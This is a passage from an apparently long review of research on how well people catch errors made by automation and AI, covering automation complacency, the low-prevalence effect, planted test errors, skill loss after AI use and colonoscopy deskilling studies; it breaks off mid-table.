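Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people keep a marker on target, manage fuel and watch engine gauges in a simple flight simulation. An automatic system looked after the gauges, but participants had to notice and correct the malfunctions it missed. For some groups, the system corrected malfunctions at a constant rate, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

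After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures on average, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The 33% average includes both more and less reliable systems, one of which missed seven of 16 malfunctions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of constant reliability more clearly than the effect of rare errors.

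When watching the gauges was their only job, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They clearly had the ability, and with three jobs they seem to have turned their attention to the two that needed them. Someone who isn't looking at a gauge gets no evidence from it, which would lower measured sensitivity even if their eyesight and knowledge were unchanged. An office worker who approves AI summaries between meetings is in much the same position, whereas a full-time checker is closer to the people with a single job.

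*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem. But Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several jobs should check a reliable gauge less often, and will miss some failures even when checking it as often as its reliability warrants. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people checked less often than that.

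### More misses when targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

This prevalence effect seems to come almost entirely from a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.80 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, a very large effect. The difference in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be somewhat smaller,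 because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The leading explanation is that people both demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up searching sooner. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a 2024 paper on dynamic search, disputes the part about giving up. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some simple tasks, people may also press the "no" key out of habit before they have finished looking.

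The effect also appears in hospitals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe tested expert mammogram readers on the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the experts missed 30% of the cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and 12% in the setting where it was common.

In two studies, however, rarity increased misses only when people got feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who were told after each display whether they were right missed more Ts when Ts were rare. For the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. Cox proposes that people without feedback suspect they are missing something, so they start to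 accept weaker candidates. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that rarity increased misses only with feedback.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback protected students from an assistant that was often wrong. When targets are rare, feedback makes people miss more of them. These results are compatible because feedback moves people's expectations towards the true error rate, which is high for a bad assistant and low for a good one. Readers of AI text seldom get feedback on each answer, so the prevalence effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. They may also begin to object to trivial flaws when serious ones become rare. But a reader who has heard that a system is 99% accurate already expects few errors, and that expectation alone might raise their criterion for judging something to be an error.

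### A worked example with 1,000 texts

A reader with a d′ of 1.68 and a neutral criterion catches 80% of faulty texts and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. She might check 1,000 texts from an AI that makes an error in 20% of them, and later 1,000 from a better system that makes an error in 1%.

| | Errors | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% faulty, neutral criterion | 200 | 160 | 40 | 160 |
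| 1% faulty, neutral criterion | 10 | 8 | 2 | 198 |
| 1% faulty, higher criterion | 10 | 6 | 4 | about 76 |

With the old system, half of her objections were justified. If she keeps the same criterion with the new one, she raises 206 objections to find 8 errors, so 198 are false alarms. Her colleagues will probably complain, and she will become less willing to object. If her hit rate falls to 60% as a result, her false alarms drop to about 76. She then misses 40% of errors instead of 20%, although she can tell good texts from bad exactly as well as before. The number of errors she misses still falls from 40 to 4, because the new system makes far fewer.

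Signal detection theory also gives the criterion that would minimise the total cost of her mistakes. If p is the share of faulty texts, it is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion is best at 20% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, the best criterion rises to about 1.9, and she would catch only about 14% of the errors. A fall in her detection rate to 60% is therefore modest. At this prevalence, a 60% rate would be best only if a miss were about 37 times as bad as a false alarm.

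### When the share matters more than the number

For most purposes the number of missed errors matters most, so the reader in the example is better off with the new system. If each missed error costs $100, the total falls from $4,000 to $400. But the remaining errors may be of a different kind. If the new system no longer makes small mistakes but still makes some that cost $10,000 each, the four misses cost $40,000.

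When the error is a single rare disaster, such as a fatal dose in a treatment plan, the hit rate is the chance that the reviewer prevents it. A hospital whose reviewers caught 80% of the errors in test material full of them might expect the same rate in daily work, where errors are rare, and get only 60%. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when all targets earned the same, though prevalence still affected the search more than reward did.

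The number of missed errors can also rise again if better AI leads people to produce much more text. With a 1% error rate and 40% of errors missed, 40 errors would go undetected in 10,000 texts, as many as in 1,000 texts from the old system. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a review agency makes mistakes half as often but receives three times as many applications because companies develop products with AI. Harmful approvals then grow by 50%.

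### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Checking takes effort, so people also have less reason to do it when errors are rare. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple economic model in which a person can either follow a machine's advice or find the right answer for certain at a cost, C. A right decision is worth 1, so checking makes sense only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than C.

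Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1, checking reduces the payoff by 0.10, and the machine has the same chance of being wrong in every case. If that chance is 12%, the person checks everything and is always right. If it is 8%, the person checks nothing and is right 92% of the time. The better machine leads to worse decisions, but the person still gains because their average payoff rises from 0.90 to 0.92. The loss falls on those who depend on the decisions but don't do the checking, such as an employer or a patient.

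Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or always, and he told them how accurate it was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications and none on the remaining 32, which supplied the results. This table leaves out the perfect system and adjusts for the recruiters' backgrounds:

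| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, although they did not open significantly more of its sections. But the two groups were about equally likely to make the right decision (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI scored higher only on the measure that included confidence, and that difference was borderline (p of about 0.05).

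Recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better than those without AI, though not significantly so, and nobody tested them without AI afterwards. Yet people often cite the experiment as proof that good AI makes workers careless. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick, which claims, without support from the data, that these recruiters became "less skilled in their own judgment" and made worse decisions than those with no AI.

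They would also have been right in about 85% of cases, instead of 74%, if they had followed the AI every time. They must have overruled good advice far more often than they corrected bad advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time checking a system they believe is more accurate, but only weak evidence that this made their decisions worse. The paper does not report what share of the AI's errors each group caught, and the AI was a prediction algorithm that gave recommendations, not a language model.

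### Experiments with text from language models

The next step is to vary how often text from a language model contains errors and count how many readers catch. No experiment seems to have done this yet. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment, comes close. It varied how many errors participants saw, including one, three and five, but measured how much they would bid to use the AI, which reflects their opinion of the tool rather than their ability to find its mistakes.

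*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of ordinary use, looked for signs that people who review code with AI get used to it. Approval rates followed a steady trend over time, but the language of the reviews did not deteriorate. The trend in approvals could reflect less careful checking or better code, and it is impossible to tell which without a count of missed errors.

In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some users said they check an answer when something in it looks suspicious. This habit becomes less effective as systems improve if the obvious mistakes disappear first. An obvious mistake prompts these users to check the whole answer, and they might then find a subtler one. Without that prompt, they would be less likely to find the subtle mistakes, even if those were no more common than before.

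### Planting known errors

If people miss errors because they expect few, one remedy is to add artificial ones. Airport security has long done this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. When a screener spots it, the machine immediately shows that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. The system is mainly meant to train and monitor staff, and it is much less clear whether it also helps them find real weapons.

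*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback was the only one that worked, but it also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets through a visual search task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. About half the students also got 50 displays with planted Ts, scattered among the others. The rest got 50 extra displays in a single burst, and half of those contained a T. Both methods helped students find more of the real Ts, with no significant change in false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the planted targets helped by making targets seem more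 common, rather than through the feedback given on them.

The benefit did not extend to types of target that the researchers never planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking from an experiment in which 80% of the planted targets were the same letter suggested why. Students looked first at shapes resembling that letter, but did not inspect more of the display overall.

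Becker and colleagues interpret the extra hits as better discrimination, because false alarms stayed the same. But false alarms were so rare that a small change in criterion would be hard to detect. In the eye-tracking experiment, hits rose from 68% to 76%. If false alarms started at 1%, a change in criterion alone would have raised them only to about 1.8%, or roughly one extra false alarm per student. The eye movements are stronger evidence of better discrimination than the false-alarm rates are.

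It is also unclear whether planting known cases works better than adding a second reader. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

The method is harder to use with text. A baggage screener can see a gun in the image, but a reader has to look up a reference to discover that it is invented, so extra alertness helps only if it leads to more checking. Errors are also harder to define than guns. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which observers looked for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. Errors in a report are a much looser category than any used in that experiment.

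The planted errors would also have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what those will be. Reviewers who get used to planted wrong dates may look harder at dates and overlook a missing penalty clause. Each kind of error is much rarer than errors in general. In a baggage-screening game, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

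Planting errors also takes a lot of work. To raise the share of faulty texts from 1% to 10%, an organisation with 1,000 texts would have to add 100 faulty ones. Someone has to write them, check that they contain only the intended errors and remove them before anyone acts on them. A false claim is also harder to take back than a fictitious bomb, which an airport can delete from the screen without consequences. Readers who miss the claim may remember it, and having read it once can make it seem truer the next time.

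## Tests of unaided detection after a period of AI use

Few studies have tested whether people are worse at detecting errors on their own after a period of AI use. Most studies of unaided performance concern mathematics, programming or reading, and many test people minutes after they lose access to the AI.

### A month of checking news with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 adults from the United States and Britain through three sessions of about 40 minutes each, at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged four new ones without the chatbot. Half of the items in every set were fake.

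The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, searched the web for each headline and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer in up to nine exchanges. People's accuracy on the headlines they discussed with it rose by 22, 15 and 26 percentage points in the three sessions. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and people who started with a right one kept it in 99%.

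But people got no better at judging news by themselves. The table shows how their unaided accuracy on new items changed between week 0 and week 4. The figures for fabricated and real news are the study's estimates of the change per two weeks, doubled to cover all four weeks.

| When people judged the items | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| At the start of a session | −6.8 points, not significant |
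| Straight after using the chatbot, all items | −15.3 points |
| Straight after using the chatbot, fabricated news | about −26 points |
| Straight after using the chatbot, real news | about −3 points, not significant |

Accuracy at the start of a session is the better measure of skill, because people were fresh and, in weeks 2 and 4, had gone two weeks without the chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the study can't rule out either a serious loss or no loss. The score was slightly higher in week 2 than in week 0.

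The larger fall appeared after people had just spent much of a session with an adviser that was nearly always right. If the ability itself had faded over the month, people should have done as badly at the start of the last session as at the end. Rani and colleagues accept that short-term dependency or tiredness explains at least part of the fall, and that people seem to recover between sessions. Yet they warn in their abstract that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". A non-significant change of 6.8 points is weak evidence for that warning.

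Tiredness alone doesn't explain why people did worse at the end of the last session than at the end of the first, because the sessions were about equally long. But people may have lost interest sooner once they knew the routine. The final test also had six items instead of four in weeks 2 and 4, because it included two repeats that the analysis left out.

### Reading the fall through hits and false alarms

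In this task, a hit is a fabricated item that someone calls fake, and a false alarm is a real item that someone calls fake. In the test taken after using the chatbot, hits fell by about 26 points between weeks 0 and 4. False alarms rose by about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

If people had only become more willing to believe what they saw, their false alarms should have fallen too, by an amount that depends on their initial rates of hits and false alarms. The chatbot's success at correcting people implies that they were right about 73% of the time before it helped them, so the table assumes 75% hits and 25% false alarms in week 0.

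| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0, assumed | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| Week 4, with the changes the study found | 49% | 28% | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Week 4, if only the criterion had moved | 49% | about 8% | 1.35 | 0.70 |

On these assumptions, if people had only become more willing to judge news real (a change in criterion), their accuracy on real news would have risen from 75% to about 92%. Instead, accuracy stayed roughly flat, and the top of the confidence interval was a rise of only about 9 points. So by the end of the later sessions, people seem to have become worse at telling real news from fabricated news, not just more trusting. This conclusion would be weaker if accuracy on real news had started close to 100%, leaving little room to rise.

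Lower sensitivity may reflect careless looking rather than lost skill. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to trust the AI stopped scrutinising suspicious claims. Someone who no longer looks for odd shadows will miss fakes identifiable only by their shadows, but can still mistake real photographs for fakes on first impression. One participant thought a real photograph of voting in Kyrgyzstan was fake because the soldiers in it made it look staged. Careless looking would also explain why people had recovered much of their accuracy by the start of the next session.

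### Limits of the news study

Rani and colleagues point out that they had no group that did the sessions without a chatbot. Boredom, or a harder set of pictures in week 4, could have caused the decline.

Each test also contained only two fabricated items, so a person could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on them, and 67 people gave at most 134 such judgments a week. The paper reports 1,512 ratings per phase, but 67 people rating four items in each of three sessions would produce only 804. The main statistical test appears to use about 660 ratings, possibly because the researchers dropped items that people had already seen elsewhere. Of the 105 people who started, 28 left before the end, and the researchers excluded another 10 who failed attention checks.

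The chatbot was also unusually reliable. Before the study began, Rani and colleagues removed the six news items out of 55 that it had misclassified. Participants had no reason to check its answers, so the study can't show what happens when people sometimes catch an assistant's mistakes. Real fact-checking tools do make mistakes. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues in which a language model's imperfect fact-checks made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even while they had its help.

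The task only partly tested error detection. The fakes came from AI generators, so a participant could recognize a picture as AI-generated from its strange lighting and reject it without knowing whether the headline was true. Some headlines were also easy to recognize as fake. One described the World Economic Forum as a meeting of the world's wealthiest people to plan further exploitation of the financial system.

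It is unclear whether participants could have learned much from the conversations. One participant, who had already called the Forum item fake, asked the chatbot who headed the Forum, what he was worth and why he had founded it. The chatbot replied with facts about the Forum but didn't discuss the picture or explain how to check the headline. The participant's confidence that the item was fake rose from 60% to 75%.

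Many people nevertheless felt they had learned. Rani and colleagues put 18 of the 67 in a group that began sceptical and later gained confidence in the AI, and one of the 18 said they had learned from it to compare sources. These groupings are rough, though, since the paper uses the same remark as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

### Skills that people never acquired

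Programming offers a closer look at error detection because debugging, or finding faults in code, is a recognised skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of experience, but Trio was new to them. They had up to 35 minutes, and half the programmers could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

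According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The group with AI didn't finish significantly faster, averaging about 23 minutes compared with 25 for the other group.

The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study failed to gain a skill rather than losing one. No participant knew Trio beforehand, and the quiz covered seven Trio concepts. It didn't test whether experienced programmers had become worse at finding faults in code they already understood, and half an hour with an assistant would hardly have had that effect. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone. If so, AI removes exactly the practice that a future reviewer of AI code needs. An engineer who always lets AI handle new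 libraries could remain excellent at checking older code but be nearly useless at checking code that uses those libraries.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had reported a similar result from high-school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some students practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 and others without AI. According to Trattner's summary, the students with AI did better during practice but worse afterwards, when nobody had it. A version designed to support learning with hints largely avoided the harm. The students were still learning the material, so their lower scores again reflect something they had failed to learn.

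Students may face the same problem over years. Trattner also describes a study by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu, who used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students. After students began to use AI, their homework marks rose, their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance examinations. The study wasn't randomised, so its estimates assume that students who took up AI would otherwise have progressed like those who had not yet done so. That assumption would fail if students turned to AI because they had started to struggle.

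Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that anyone forgot anything. Schools keep teaching new material, so a student who learns less of it will fall behind even if she remembers everything she knew before. The outcome for society may be just as bad, because a generation that never learns to check calculations won't catch an AI's errors in them. Tests of experienced workers would not reveal this problem.

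### Effort withdrawn

People also give up sooner after they lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had some people work through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and others work alone. The researchers had given the AI each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

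The table shows the results for those last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The group without AI shrank from 163 to 120 and the group with AI only from 191 to 185, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with three easy problems before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping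 was no longer significant.

More frequent skipping accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap between the AI group and its comparison group in each experiment, assuming the AI group would have solved the extra problems at its usual rate. The rest of the gap comes from problems that people attempted. In the reading experiment, for example, people who had used AI solved about 83% of the problems they tried, compared with about 90% for the others. The people who had used AI may have tried less hard on those problems too, since someone can enter a careless answer instead of pressing "skip".

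The people without AI had also had more practice. They had just worked through a dozen or so fraction problems, and the screen showed them the right solution whenever they made a mistake. Those who copied the AI's answers missed most of this. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the experiments show a mixture of reduced effort and missed practice rather than lost skill.

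Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people put in less effort after using AI. An AI that finishes a task in seconds may change people's sense of how long the task should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn that they could have solved it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test either directly. They also do not show how long the effect lasts, because the test came immediately after the AI use.

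The reading results come nearest to error detection, since Flores Cruz's dissertation found that reading comprehension predicted how well people spotted inconsistencies. Checking a text also depends heavily on persistence, because a reviewer has to open the third source even after the first two turn out to be fine. If ten minutes of instant answers make people a little quicker to give up, they might skip that third source, though none of these experiments tested this. Participants were asked to do their best but had no other reason to care about the result. A reward for accuracy, like the one that helped people resist wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment, might restore much of the effort.

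### Hints instead of answers

Several of these studies suggest that people keep more of their ability, or learn more, when the AI gives hints or explanations instead of finished answers. Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks because people chose how to use the AI.

In the second fractions experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the 12% who said they had not used it solved 89%. People who never had AI solved 77%. These results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless or that copying answers is harmful, because people with AI chose how to use it.

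But people who ignored the AI also scored 12 points higher than people who never had it, although both groups had worked alone. The two groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps because confident people saw no need for help. The pretest had only three easy problems and was too coarse to detect this. Similar differences could explain much of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

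Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores were 24% to 39% for three of these and 65% to 86% for the other three, in which people asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions. People who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it had the highest average. The six groups had only 26 people in total, so one strong programmer could change a group's average a great deal.

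In the news study, people whose chatbot had asked guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (r = 0.29), although they had done slightly worse while using it. The same analysis covered about twenty other conversational strategies, and this result was only just statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Randomised comparisons deserve more weight. One is Bastani and colleagues' test of a hint-giving tutor. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports another, with 274 participants and four areas of mathematics. People who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for people who got no help. Those who got the help used it as they would a textbook and still had to solve the problems, so contact with AI-written material doesn't harm learning in itself.

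Trattner's own data are less encouraging about solving the problem by redesigning the interface. One of his two interfaces gave the verdict first, while the other showed the evidence and asked people for their own judgment before revealing the verdict. In his delayed test, the odds of a correct answer were, if anything, about a fifth lower for people who had used the evidence-first version, though the confidence interval just includes no difference.

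### Studies that found no harm

Not every study finds that people do worse after the AI is taken away. Sheer Karny and colleagues reported in 2024 that an AI helped people make decisions in a task where the situation kept changing. As Trattner describes the study, the researchers detected neither a loss of skill afterwards nor any lasting benefit. A small study can miss modest effects in either direction, so this result doesn't prove that there was no loss or benefit, or that the two cancelled out.

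*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also found that AI improved people's performance while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among 97 participants, those who did best with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). This might mean that heavy delegation hurts unaided performance, but it might equally mean that weaker participants delegated more and got good scores from the AI.

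People who had used the AI also rated their success in an unaided round higher than did people who had never used the AI. A reviewer with the same misplaced confidence would be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Shen and Tamkin mention two more studies in which the benefit of AI disappeared when people no longer had the tool. Wu and colleagues studied writing tasks such as social media posts and performance reviews. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to nontechnical consultants doing data science tasks and compared its effect to an exoskeleton. The comparison implies that people who stop using AI return to their earlier level of ability without losing skills they already had, though this is inconvenient for an employer who relied on the gain.

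### Longer periods and later tests

Delayed tests are rare. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui, published in 2025, in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework had lasting gaps in what they remembered. Such gaps could make errors harder to notice, but the students were learning the material for the first time, so the trial provides little evidence about people who already know their subject.

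A German pilot study followed AI users for about six months, longer than any of the experiments. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at one institute three times. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. Participants also attempted four mathematical problems, from calculating a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

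Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the difficult part of problem-solving has moved from producing answers to verifying them. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed they were right was 35 percentage points higher than the share who were, and fewer felt able to prove it. Confidence in verifying the harder answers also declined over the study, which could be a warning sign, or good news if people had learned how hard ChatGPT's answers are to check.

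The study cannot show whether anyone's ability changed. It had 21 participants in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some left and others joined, so a difference between surveys may only reflect different people. The study had no comparison group or statistical tests, and participants could use ChatGPT on the problems, so it did not measure what they could do alone.

The headline figures are hard to interpret. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest problem and 81%, 67% and 48% on harder ones. The first three exact percentages match 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, but the last matches 11 out of 23, so the figures seem to combine groups of different sizes, possibly from different surveys. They also compare easy problems with hard ones and do not measure change over time.

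### How the studies compare

None of these studies combines months of regular AI use, a group without AI, a delayed test and a count of the errors people miss in new AI text. Rani and colleagues used repeated sessions and a two-week gap but had no comparison group. Most of the randomised experiments had little or no delay. The table lists the main studies.

| Study | AI use | Group without AI | Delay before the unaided test | New items | Error detection measured |
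|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Three sessions in four weeks | No | Two weeks at the start of later sessions, none at the end | Yes | Partly: real or fake news pictures |
| Trattner | One session with ten claims | Yes, practised with sources | About eight days | Yes | Yes: true or false health claims, but not AI errors |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Yes | None | Yes | Partly: debugging questions |
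| Bastani and colleagues | Practice in school mathematics | Yes | Little or none | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 to 15 minutes | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Up to 30 months | Yes, but not randomised | None set by the researchers | Yes, school exams | No |
| Hümmer and colleagues | About six months | No | No unaided test | Apparently the same four problems | No, only confidence in checking |

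## Evidence from working professionals

Experienced professionals did their work for years before AI arrived, so they had the skill that AI might erode. Some of their work was recorded both before and after AI arrived. The best-known records come from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths on a video image rather than work with text.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI after they had started using it regularly.

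The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after AI arrived. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

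Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The detection rate is not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. It is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one. If 40% of patients had one before AI, two very different changes would produce the same fall:

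| | Patients with an adenoma | Hit rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40% | 71% | 28.4% |
| After AI, doctors miss more | 40% | 56% | 22.4% |
| After AI, fewer patients have one | 31.5% | 71% | 22.4% |

### The dispute over the cause

Patients were slightly younger after AI was introduced (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger patients, so if the share of older patients fell by five percentage points, the detection rate would fall by only about one point. Having more men should have raised it.

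Unrecorded differences are harder to dismiss. The records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time.

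The clinics had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American specialists, Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap. Shorter inspections would suggest that doctors were rushing, while finding less in inspections of the same length would be better evidence that they had lost ability.

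Another objection, raised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), is that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in other outcomes. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall just missed statistical significance because the number varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas stayed level, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination, but they tend to be larger, so a less watchful doctor might still see them.

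The result also depends heavily on a few people. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that AI affects female doctors more. It seems more likely that a few doctors with unusually high rates moved back towards the average. The researchers suggest the same explanation for the clinics that started highest.

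The detection rate with AI is another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI has raised the rate by about eight percentage points on average. At these clinics, however, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. The difference was not significant after adjustment, but it suggests that something else had changed for all patients, such as who they were or how busy the clinics were. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI lowers doctors' unaided performance, which then makes AI look better than it is in trials that compare examinations with and without it, and the data fit both explanations.

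Even if the doctors did miss more, lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because they were practising unaided detection almost as much as before. They did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not counting any among the 400 left out, compared with 795 in the first. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers' explanation is that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI, which is a change in effort more than ability.

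Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study more favourably in a letter to the journal. They argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and say the study shows it, but the study did not measure what doctors focused on. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

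### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
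|---|---|---|---|
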